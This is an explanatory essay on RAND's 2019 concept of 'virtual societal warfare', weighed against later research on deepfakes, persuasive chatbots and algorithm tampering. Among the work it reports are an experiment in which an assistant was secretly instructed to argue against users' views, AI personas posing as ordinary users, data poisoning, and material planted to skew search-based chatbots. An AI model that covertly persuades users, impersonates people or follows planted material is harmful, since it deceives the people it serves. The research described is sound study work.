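# Virtual societal warfare: RAND's 2019 analysis of AI-enabled manipulation as a security threat

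## What does RAND mean by "virtual societal warfare"?

Virtual societal warfare is a slow campaign by a hostile state or group to weaken another society by tampering with the information it depends on. It includes propaganda and faked video, as well as quiet interference with the databases, software and connected devices that hospitals, banks and governments rely on for everyday decisions. Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proposed the term in *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare* and argued that democracies had so far seen only the beginnings of what such campaigns might do.

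Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, wrote the study with four colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term competition between the United States and its rivals, sponsored it. Russian interference in the 2016 US election prompted the study. As Pollard, Segal and Devost recount in *Trust War* (2018), the security firm CrowdStrike reported in June 2016 that hackers affiliated with the Russian government had broken into the networks of the Democratic National Committee. Leaks of stolen emails continued until election day. Facebook later identified more than $100,000 worth of divisive advertisements bought by the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg group linked to the Kremlin.

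### Where the study came from

The study is the second half of a project. In the first half, *Hostile Social Manipulation*, Mazarr, Casey and colleagues (2019) examined what Russia and China had done. They read sources in English, Russian and Chinese, interviewed experts and former participants in Russian disinformation work, and compared Russian campaigns with opinion polls, support for pro-Russian parties and defense policy in the target countries.

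RAND found plentiful data on outputs (posts, clicks, likes) but almost no meaningful evidence on outcomes, meaning changes in what people believed or did. Effects so far looked marginal. Inflated claims about Russian and Chinese activity seemed to have helped Moscow and Beijing more than the activity itself, and Russian officials apparently counted the uproar as a partial success whether or not anyone had changed their mind. It was also hard to establish who was behind the activity. In RAND's press release *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019), co-author Alyssa Demus said that the evidence often pointed to Russian sponsorship but rarely proved it.

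Such weak results are an odd basis for warning of a new form of war. RAND argued that they might be temporary, because Russia and China were investing heavily and would soon have far better tools in artificial intelligence, convincing fake video and networked household devices. The whole second study depends on this inference from little effect so far to grave danger later. The evidence of Russian and Chinese intent supports part of it, but the rest depends on what the technologies turn out to do.

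The other starting point was an earlier RAND book about the United States itself. Kavanagh and Rich (2018), in *Truth Decay*, described four connected trends in American public life:

- growing disagreement about facts, and about how to interpret facts and data
- a blurring of the line between opinion and fact
- a rise in the volume and influence of opinion and personal experience relative to fact
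- falling trust in sources of factual information that people used to respect

Mazarr and colleagues see Truth Decay as the main problem, along with a widening gap between rich and poor and a loss of confidence in elites. They say these conditions make hostile manipulation more effective.

### Three kinds of attack

The study's basic term is *infosphere*, the whole process by which a society produces, spreads and perceives information. This includes newspapers, television, social media and the algorithms that turn data into decisions. Mazarr and colleagues sort attacks that use information into three categories.

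One is spreading narratives to change what people believe, through propaganda, public diplomacy or social media posts. When the intent is hostile, RAND calls this *hostile social manipulation*, which it defines as the "purposeful, systematic generation and dissemination of information" to harm a target country by affecting beliefs, attitudes and behavior.

Another is the classic cyberattack, which uses a network to reach a physical target. In December 2015, for example, hackers based in Russia took almost 60 electrical substations in western Ukraine offline and left more than 230,000 people without power. Mazarr and colleagues call such an effort a *cyber infrastructure attack* when it aims at catastrophic damage, and set these attacks aside as a separate subject.

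RAND regards a third category of attack as new. An aggressor could corrupt the databases, algorithms and networks that a society uses to assess loans, diagnose illness, stock shops or sentence criminals. These systems would then start to give bad results, without the aggressor having to persuade anyone or physically destroy anything.

*Virtual societal warfare* is a broad, persistent campaign that combines such corruption with older methods of persuasion. The definition is slightly inconsistent. Mazarr and colleagues call it the most extreme form of hostile social manipulation, which would make it a subset, but elsewhere they write that it "includes but goes well beyond" social manipulation. The broader definition fits their examples better, since tampering with a database is not disseminating information in any ordinary sense.

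RAND justifies each word of the term. The campaign is "virtual" because it mostly avoids physical violence, and "societal" because targets and participants come from all over society and the aim is to damage its functioning, trust and eventually stability. RAND defends "warfare", the boldest of the three words, on the ground that in the most elaborate cases an aggressor would be seeking a decisive victory that left the target country subject to its will. It often uses the milder "virtual societal aggression" for the same thing.

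Their summary lists eight techniques, which an attacker could combine freely:

- running propaganda and disinformation through many channels, including social media
- producing masses of plausible fake video and audio, so that people lose confidence in a shared reality
- discrediting *mediating institutions*, the bodies people rely on to tell true claims from false ones
- corrupting the databases on which much of the economy depends
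- manipulating *algorithmic decisionmaking*, the use of automated data processing to make or recommend choices, both to disrupt daily business and to deepen grievances
- exploiting weak points in the *Internet of Things*, the network of everyday devices, from thermostats to cars, that collect and exchange data
- hijacking virtual reality, which surrounds a user with an artificial scene, or augmented reality, which lays artificial images over the real one
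- slipping commands into chatbots and similar systems, to waste time or cause distress

The first three would have been familiar to a Cold War propagandist, except for the quality of the fakes. The other five are possible only in a society that has automated much of its routine work.

A hospital example shows how easily cyberattacks and manipulation can overlap. Suppose an attacker makes a small change to an algorithm that thousands of hospitals use to diagnose cancer. Treatment goes wrong, and some patients may die early, so the attack has physical effects like those of a classic cyberattack. But patients and doctors also lose faith in the country's medical institutions, which is the sort of result a propagandist wants. Mazarr and colleagues would classify the attack as a cyberattack if its main purpose was physical damage, and as manipulation if it was mainly meant to cause confusion and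 loss of confidence. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a hospital looking at a corrupted program would usually have no way of knowing which the attacker intended.

### Slow, deniable, and aimed at trust

Mazarr and colleagues expect most such attacks to be gradual. A devastating strike on a power grid invites retaliation, but a long run of small failures may not look like an attack, because victims will see what resemble the ordinary flaws of very complicated systems. The same methods would count as physical cyberwar instead if they were used all at once to cripple a society.

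Concealment also shifts blame away from the attacker, because patients who never learn that a foreign agency altered their diagnoses will blame the hospital instead. A successful attack would leave little trace, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than usual that no attacks have happened, and a string of software failures would not prove that one had.

According to RAND, trust is the main target because modern societies already have too little of it. RAND draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people in advanced societies must depend for their safety and prosperity on technical systems they neither understand nor control. Someone who boards an airliner or takes a prescribed drug is trusting thousands of strangers and many machines. Attacks on information systems would weaken this trust and leave people with a lasting sense of insecurity.

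Manipulation threatens *generalized trust*, the willingness to rely on strangers, as well as trust in institutions. Generalized trust varies widely between countries. In some Scandinavian countries, well over half of people tell pollsters that others can generally be trusted, while in Brazil and Turkey the figure has been close to single digits. Where it is low, people have to spell out deals and rules in far more detail. Mazarr and colleagues fear that manipulation will replace generalized trust with *particularized trust*, in which people rely only on their own group. They see this effect in Russian campaigns that supported both sides of American disputes over race and class.

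The claim that faulty algorithms would make the public less trusting has weaker support than the rest of the argument. Mazarr and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who think their institutions perform badly trust them less, and perhaps trust one another less too. They call this only "some evidence", and the research covers how people judge institutions in general, not the effects of covert sabotage.

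### Earlier versions of the idea

Others had been working toward the same concept for a couple of years. In April 2017, Rand Waltzman, an information scientist at RAND, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that ordinary cybersecurity protects machines but not people's minds (*Senate Hearing 115-426*). Waltzman wanted a new field of "cognitive security" to study and defend against the manipulation of large groups online.

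In one of Waltzman's examples, from Russia in 2011, opponents of the government were using a Twitter hashtag to organize a demonstration when government supporters flooded the hashtag with automated junk at ten tweets a second. Twitter's servers kept running and nobody had broken its rules, but people looking for instructions could no longer find them. In another case, from April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Stocks lost roughly $136 billion in value and regained it within about five minutes. Waltzman argued that such tricks work when the attacker has correctly judged an audience's "cognitive vulnerability", its readiness to accept a claim that fits its existing fears. Mazarr and colleagues adopted that phrase.

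Herbert Lin of Stanford and Jackie Kerr, then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offered a second version in August 2017. Their draft used the term "information/influence warfare and manipulation", which also appears in *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in 'brain space'*, an article from Lin's research center, CISAC. They later changed it to "information warfare and influence operations". Lin and Kerr (2017), in *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, define this as the deliberate use of information to confuse or mislead an adversary, and perhaps to influence its choices. They are more careful than RAND about the word "warfare", and state that the activity does not amount to war under international law. The draft also says that the damage is to knowledge, truth and confidence "rather than physical or digital artifacts". Mazarr and colleagues rightly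 call the concept very close to their own hostile social manipulation, but Lin and Kerr's definition would not easily cover an attack on a hospital's diagnostic software, which is a digital artifact.

The concept closest to virtual societal warfare is the "trust war" described by Pollard and colleagues. They complained that defense planners had focused on physical destruction, which they called the "bytes and blood" scenario, while real attackers were targeting confidence in institutions and data. Their main example is the clearing house, which settles trades between financial firms. If hackers altered its records, banks could no longer be sure what they owned or owed. The tampering could be harder to notice than a website crash. Engineers would have to take the system offline and compare its data with earlier copies, if any existed, and everyone would then have to agree on which copy was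 right. Pollard and colleagues acknowledged that no such attack on the financial system had yet happened, but they worried that attacks of this type would spread to connected devices, health data and legal records.

Much of RAND's supposedly new category was therefore already in print by January 2018. Mazarr and colleagues quote the article with approval, and Adam Segal, one of its authors, was a formal peer reviewer of their study. The study broadened the idea by treating data corruption and the older practice of persuasion as parts of a single campaign, and by examining a long list of technologies for other vulnerabilities.

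### How they worked, and a caveat

The study draws on existing research and includes no original experiment. Mazarr and colleagues first surveyed work on trends in the information environment, the social science of attitudes and trust, and emerging technologies, and asked how each might develop over the next five to ten years. They then used scenario planning, in which analysts write detailed accounts of possible futures to think through their consequences. Their three scenarios are set between 2024 and 2026.

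Mazarr and colleagues write that the future of something this complex is "impossible to forecast with any accuracy". They call the dates in their scenarios "somewhat arbitrary", and they designed the scenarios to highlight risks. This method can show that a danger is conceivable and coherent, but not how likely it is, and they give no probabilities.

Mazarr and colleagues' most important qualification is that manipulators exploit divisions in a society but can rarely create them. The companion study had reached the same conclusion about Russia and China, which looked for existing divisions in other countries. The second study adds some evidence from the United States, where political polarization was rising before social media existed and has grown as much or more among older Americans, who use social media less. Mazarr and colleagues also found no good evidence that the public is worse informed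 than it used to be. They conclude that a country cannot fix its underlying problems with policies aimed only at foreign manipulation.

The qualification applies to some of the eight techniques more than others. It comes from research on persuasion, where a message needs a receptive audience. An altered cancer algorithm would injure patients even in a harmonious country, though the resulting loss of public trust would still depend on how much trust there was beforehand.

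## How would such an attack work, and what does the evidence show?

An attacker could damage a society's trust by influencing what people believe or by interfering with the systems that make decisions about them. There is more evidence on the first route because researchers can test it experimentally, for example by paying volunteers to argue with a chatbot. The second is harder to test, since researchers cannot sabotage a bank to see whether its customers stop trusting it.

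### Why firm opinions resist

People receive far more information than they can check, so they rely on shortcuts. According to Mazarr and colleagues, people are more likely to believe a claim if they have heard it before, if several sources make it, if their friends accept it, or if it fits what they already think. Repetition makes a claim more believable even to people who know the subject. When one person keeps repeating an opinion, listeners can come to think that many people hold it. On Facebook, messages urging people to vote worked better alongside pictures of friends who had already voted.

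The same shortcuts protect firm opinions. Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when people use information to defend a conclusion they have already reached. Mazarr and colleagues cite a study in which David Redlawsk and two co-authors measured how much contrary information it takes to overcome this habit. Such information strengthened people's views until it made up nearly 15 percent of everything they received, and they began to question their views only when it reached nearly 30 percent. The lower figure is less certain because other researchers have had trouble reproducing this kind of "backfire". Even on a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to change them, about 70 percent of the opinions did not change.

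An outsider who wants to change people's minds would therefore have to supply much of what they read. Finding and provoking people who already hold a strong view should be easier. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that hostile campaigns will do better by "working within established beliefs rather than trying to change them", for example by pushing people with strong views into extreme actions.

Mazarr and colleagues allow for some exceptions. Many people have no settled opinion on whether NATO should defend the Baltic states, for instance, so a manipulator might shape their views from the start. They also mention a Pew Research Center poll in which about 20 percent of Americans said something on social media had changed their mind about a political issue. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and the question covered honest argument as well as manipulation.

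### Russian posts in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the best-known Russian influence campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from Russian accounts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

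In the last month before the election, an average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Russian posts made up less than 3 percent of the three combined, far below the level at which Redlawsk's subjects began to doubt themselves, and the typical user saw none.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. They estimated that the posts lowered Donald Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

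The researchers observed people rather than running an experiment, so they could not establish cause. They studied only Twitter, and the leak of hacked Democratic emails may have mattered more than any post. For nearly all the opinion measures, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), but not smaller effects.

The study is also better at testing whether Russian posts changed people's views than whether they provoked people to act. The posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, the group RAND would expect them to affect. Eady and colleagues saw no sign that these people became more polarized, but they did not measure whether anyone harassed an opponent or joined an angry protest.

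### Chatbots that persuade

In 2019, Mazarr and colleagues reported that companies were still struggling to build a chatbot that could schedule a meeting. They predicted that a system that could converse like a person, cheaply and at scale, would transform social media. Such systems now exist, and in experiments they change political opinions far more than one would expect from research showing that attitudes are hard to change.

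*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation lasting about nine minutes moved them by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

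Experiments around real elections have had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that favored one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do. More than 2,300 Americans took part, exchanging three rounds of messages with the model, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots seemed to work best on people who initially opposed the candidate. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

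The models seem to win by making more arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but lying may not help an attacker much. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive.

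These experiments give less support to RAND's concern about *microtargeting*, which means using data about small groups or individuals to tailor messages to them. Mazarr and colleagues expected advertisers, and then manipulators, to adjust their appeals to a person's current mood or tiredness. In the 2025 experiments, giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average and always less than 1 point. The information covered people's opinions, demographics and politics but not their changing moods, so the experiments did not test the most elaborate form of microtargeting that RAND described.

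Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second experiment, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. These results partly support RAND's inference about provocation and conversion. An attacker who wants action would therefore do better to look for sympathizers, as Mazarr and colleagues supposed, but opponents were easier to convert than they thought. The comparison of supporters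 with others was exploratory, and signing a petition is much less extreme than the actions RAND had in mind.

### What happens outside the experiment

All these chatbot studies paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users got an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation.

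Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a hypothetical ballot proposal, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. Eady and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as that of the hidden persuasion.

The hidden persuasion mostly failed because it seldom happened. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users who did encounter it usually got a brief aside. Those likely to give the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those likely to give few, yet their opinions shifted no more.

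Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, so the effects might be even smaller on a contentious election topic. But they also kept the assistant restrained. A company or intruder willing to risk discovery could push harder, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

To manipulate people through a chatbot, a foreign government must also get them to talk to its own or take control of one they already use. It could instead join conversations people are already having. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) describes AI-run personas that pose as ordinary users, comment and ask leading questions, so that an opinion appears to have spread on its own.

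This would combine repetition, several apparent sources and peer influence, three of the conditions that Mazarr and colleagues thought most helpful to a manipulator. Scala offers a framework for analysts but no measurements. The chatbot experiments mostly paired one person with one chatbot, so they provide little evidence of what a crowd of fake neighbors could do.

### Tampering with the systems themselves

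Mazarr and colleagues survey nine technologies. Precision targeting, fake audio and video, and surveillance would mainly help a propagandist. The other six could become targets.

| Target | What an attacker might alter | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The data from which it learns | It learns the wrong behavior or misreads images |
| Decision algorithms | The rules, or the data behind them | Loans, jobs or university places go to the wrong people |
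| Connected devices | Settings and sensor readings | Wrong deliveries, worse traffic, mistaken prescriptions |
| Voice assistants | The answers | Users get false information or contempt |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Details of the artificial scene | Stress, frustration or planted messages |
| Blockchains (shared digital ledgers) | Records of who owns what | Loss of assets that exist only in digital form |

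The RAND researchers were least worried about blockchain records, because many users hold and check copies of the same ledger. They were more worried about connected devices. Citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, they argued that companies making cars or home appliances would not update their software as diligently as software companies do.

By 2019, attackers had got into Gmail accounts through refrigerators, held homes to ransom through their thermostats, and taken over internet-connected cameras. Hackers had also stolen personnel records from the US government. These cases make it plausible that an intruder could get into many everyday systems. But none was a campaign to quietly skew civilian decisions, which is the new part of virtual societal warfare.

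### How much harm can stay hidden?

Such a campaign has to stay hidden while doing noticeable harm. Mazarr and colleagues imagine an attacker who slightly adjusts a bank's loan algorithm, leaving no immediate evidence of tampering but producing "results that seem random and unfair". Doing both is hard, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a month and refuses about 40,000, a number that normally varies by about 1,000 from month to month. If an intruder turned 500 approvals into refusals, nobody watching the monthly totals would notice, because the change would be only half the normal variation. The public would have little to notice either, since refusals would rise by 1.25 percent and 199 in every 200 applicants would get the answer they would have got anyway. The 500 victims could not easily tell their own refusals from the 40,000 genuine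 ones. If the intruder flipped 5,000 decisions instead, many more people would suffer, but the lender would see a jump five times the usual size and start looking for the cause.

RAND would reply that the victims will blame the lender, as the patients blame their hospital, and they probably will. But 500 extra complaints may go unnoticed among those from everyone else the lender has refused. Mazarr and colleagues cite research linking social trust to fairness across countries, but that research concerns unfairness people can perceive, such as corruption or very unequal incomes.

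An attacker who caused 500 wrongful refusals a month for two years would cause 12,000 in total. But random monthly variation partly cancels out over time. If each month varies independently, the normal variation in a two-year total is only about 4,900 (1,000 times the square root of 24), so a lender with reliable records from before the intrusion would have a good chance of spotting the excess.

Concentrating the damage looks more promising for the attacker. If all 500 refusals fell on one town or ethnic group, the lender would appear prejudiced even though its national totals looked normal. This version best fits RAND's concern with deepening existing grievances. Anyone who broke the figures down by group could see the pattern, but the attacker might welcome that, as long as nobody traced it to an intrusion.

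The attacker could also announce the tampering, so that all 100,000 applicants would wonder about their own results. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) argues that breaches of private networks can lead people to doubt whether political and financial institutions can protect their information. It mentions a breach at Desjardins, a Canadian credit union, that affected about 9.7 million customers. Once announced, the tampering would work as propaganda, and an attacker might do nearly as well by announcing an intrusion that never took place.

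The lender also has better checks than a monthly total. If it ran 1,000 randomly chosen applications through a clean copy of its program, it should find about five that came out differently. This check can fail if the attacker corrupted the data the program learned from (*data poisoning*), because there may be no clean copy. Scala sees a similar danger in chatbots that search for information before answering. Someone could change their answers by planting enough misleading material where they search, without altering the chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues likewise suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested.

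Their experiment also offers rare evidence of how people react to an everyday system that someone has secretly altered. Users of the altered assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and slightly less willing to keep using it, by 0.11. They therefore held the service responsible, much as RAND would predict. Yet they reported no less trust in it than other users did, and they went on using it about as much. A wrong diagnosis or a refused mortgage would surely anger people more than an unwanted remark about basic income, but it would also give them a stronger reason to demand an investigation.

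## What do the three scenarios describe, and how do they compare with events?

Mazarr and colleagues wrote three fictional histories of what life might be like once such attacks became routine. Each starts from one change in the infosphere. In the first, people stop agreeing on what is real; in the second, they retreat into closed communities; and in the third, they hand their decisions to algorithms. RAND expected any real future to mix the three. Because RAND chose the dates loosely, it is fairer and more useful to ask whether the mechanisms in the scenarios have appeared, and whether they did the damage RAND imagined, than to grade the scenarios as forecasts.

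### The Death of Reality

In the 2025 scenario, anyone can make a convincing video by typing a few words. Institutions that might have established what is true have lost money or public confidence. Facebook has bought the *New York Times*, and Facebook's algorithm selects which stories each reader sees.

Aggressors wait until the last days before a vote to release fakes that show politicians taking bribes or insulting voters, and "several elections have clearly been affected". In 2024 someone, probably a foreign government, releases fake evidence that the US government planned the 9/11 attacks, including secret memos, a recording of Donald Rumsfeld discussing the plot with Dick Cheney, and footage of a missile hitting the Pentagon. Fact-checkers expose the fakes at once, yet a third of Americans believe them or have "serious questions".

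An operation based in China tried something similar before Taiwan's election in January 2024, using deepfake videos to promote a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that Microsoft called this the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. The deception was soon exposed, but fact-checkers work just as quickly in RAND's scenario, so this alone does not refute RAND. The imagined third of Americans is less alarming than it looks, though, because more than a third of respondents to a 2006 Scripps Howard poll already thought it likely that federal officials had taken part in the September 11 attacks or deliberately let them happen.

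Researchers who counted AI fakes in real elections found fewer than many people had feared. CETaS, a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reported in May 2024 that it had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. It then found 16 confirmed viral cases during that summer's British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The US presidential campaign had far more, but CETaS called even that volume "relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

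Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a parliamentary committee that CETaS had no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. These falsehoods were few compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who watched them often already agreed with them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* challenges RAND's reasoning more directly. In it, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, collected by WIRED magazine. In 39 of them, there was no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 deceptions would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. A human impersonator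 could have recorded the phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in New Hampshire. In the United States, "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing were seven times as common as AI content.

If a good lie was already that cheap, reaching people who did not already agree with it was always a bigger obstacle than cost. But the estimate is for a single fake, and making ten thousand different fakes for ten thousand audiences by hand would still be expensive.

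The use of AI in political ads rose steeply in the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, costing just under $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported 220 such ads by October and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Even if researchers have become better at spotting these ads, that could hardly explain a more than 2,000-fold increase in spending.

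James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat, was a frequent target of AI-generated ads. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico seems to declare that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". His victory shows that a candidate can win despite many fake ads, but not that the ads had no effect, since nobody knows how he would have done without them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

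These ads also differ from RAND's scenario because they came largely from American campaigns and political groups, and some were plainly mockery. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. Lawsuits are less of a threat to a foreign intelligence agency, so the attackers RAND had in mind may not show the same restraint.

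Foreign operators have come closer to carrying out another event RAND imagined, in which hackers plant a false story about a British politician on the *Financial Times* website and it stays up for two days. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Some legitimate outlets published the articles, so the operatives did not need to hack them.

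Even a huge supply of synthetic material may attract little attention. In the scenario, AI makes most electronic music, and jazz fans who learn that an acclaimed new group is an Amazon program are unbothered and buy its next album. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026, in "AI music toggle lets users filter content", that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share of streams. Whoever controls distribution can therefore make mass uploads matter much less.

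### Calling real evidence fake

Mazarr and colleagues briefly noted a second danger. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is fake. Researchers call this the *liar's dividend*.

Politicians have tried to benefit from suspicion of AI fakes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that Donald Trump falsely described a montage of his own gaffes as AI-generated, and said the same of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. Such suspicion can also harm honest people. Stockwell told the committee about a real candidate in Britain's 2024 election whose profile picture looked AI-edited. Rumors spread that the candidate did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse.

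In 2024 Kaylyn Schiff and two co-authors published five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals followed by invented responses from the politicians. When the report was in writing, calling it fake won back more support than apologizing or staying silent, but this mostly failed when there was video. The claims also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, which doesn't fit well with RAND's picture of doubt spreading from one institution to the next. However, the experiments were done before lifelike AI video became common, and people may now trust video less.

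People may also be too suspicious already. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of research on AI and elections, cites a pooled analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, they were good at telling true news from false, but when they erred, they were more likely to reject a true story than to believe a false one. An aggressor who wants to destroy a "shared reality" might therefore achieve more by encouraging this excessive doubt than by producing better fakes. Well-meant alarm about deepfakes could also increase that doubt.

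### Silos of Belief

In the 2024 scenario, people in the same country don't share a set of facts. The *Washington Post* no longer seeks general readers and markets itself as the "essential guide for the thoughtful progressive". Concertgoers wear goggles that show each of them a different light show. Most people think they get a wide range of news, but many ignore headlines that contradict their group's beliefs, even when a platform shows them those headlines.

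Aggressors supply each group with stories about the wickedness of the others. Mazarr and colleagues argue that they do not need to persuade a majority, because in a deadlocked political system, turning 30 percent of the public against a reform is enough to block it, particularly if those people vote in party primaries. This is one of the better arguments in the scenarios because it explains how a campaign that changes almost no one's mind could still do damage.

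The scenario also assumes that closed communities make people more hostile, and researchers have tested this. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics alter what consenting users saw. For three months, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that 23,377 Facebook users received from politically like-minded sources by about a third. About half of what a typical user saw came from such sources, so silos of a sort did exist. The users whose feeds changed saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but they showed no measurable change in any of eight outcomes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

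Another experiment in the project removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the vote. *Don't Panic Yet* reports that this had no effect on polarization, political knowledge or turnout. Three months of a different feed may be too little to undo years of habit, and people can stay in their silo through television and friends. Still, if the feed were the main thing sustaining people's hostility, one would expect some change.

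Later work suggests that the tone of posts may matter more than which side they come from. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). For ten days, some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, while others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

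The change is small, and the experiment was too short to show whether it would last or build up. The result is still evidence that the method RAND gave its aggressors could work, though the Meta experiments cast doubt on the silos. A manipulator could stir up hostility without cutting anyone off from opposing views, but would still have to reach people, which the Russian accounts of 2016 mostly failed to do.

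The scenario's other prediction was automated harassment. An official presses a button, and an AI program tries thousands of tactics to ruin a critic's life, adjusting them as the victim responds. It forges videos, corrupts police records, overheats the house through its thermostat and orders a hundred gallons of milk through the refrigerator. In the scenario, more than 8 million Americans have moved to communities cut off from the internet, and others pay private firms for protection.

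Nothing on that scale has happened, but one part of it has. In 2024, people used AI to make pornographic fakes of female British politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed and sick. Stockwell warned that more cases could make women less willing to stand for office. RAND predicted this kind of "chilling effect", though it expected foreign governments to be behind much of the abuse. The British fakes didn't require a government or an elaborate attack program. They also do harm even if nobody believes them, so the evidence that deepfakes rarely change votes doesn't show that these fakes are harmless.

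### The Rise of the Algorithms

In the last scenario, by 2026 phones, cars, toilets and toys feed a vast pool of personal data known as "The Cloud". Algorithms use it to sentence first-time offenders, direct treatment in emergency rooms and buy groceries. People go along with this under a rule they jokingly call the POPE, the "principle of passive election", which holds that you need not bother to choose if a program can predict your choice. About 90 percent of customers are satisfied, though the programs' designers often cannot explain a particular result.

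Hackers called "tuners" make small changes to these programs. Security firms suspect thousands of cases but have proved only a few dozen. In one, a hiring program excludes minority candidates. In another, a cancer-screening program tells thousands of healthy people that they may be ill. A third program recommends long sentences for offenders who are likely to reform and short ones for those likely to reoffend.

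The proven cases cause most of the loss of trust, because they make people suspect every other algorithm too. The attacker would therefore benefit if the tampering were discovered, much as announcing it would help in the lender example.

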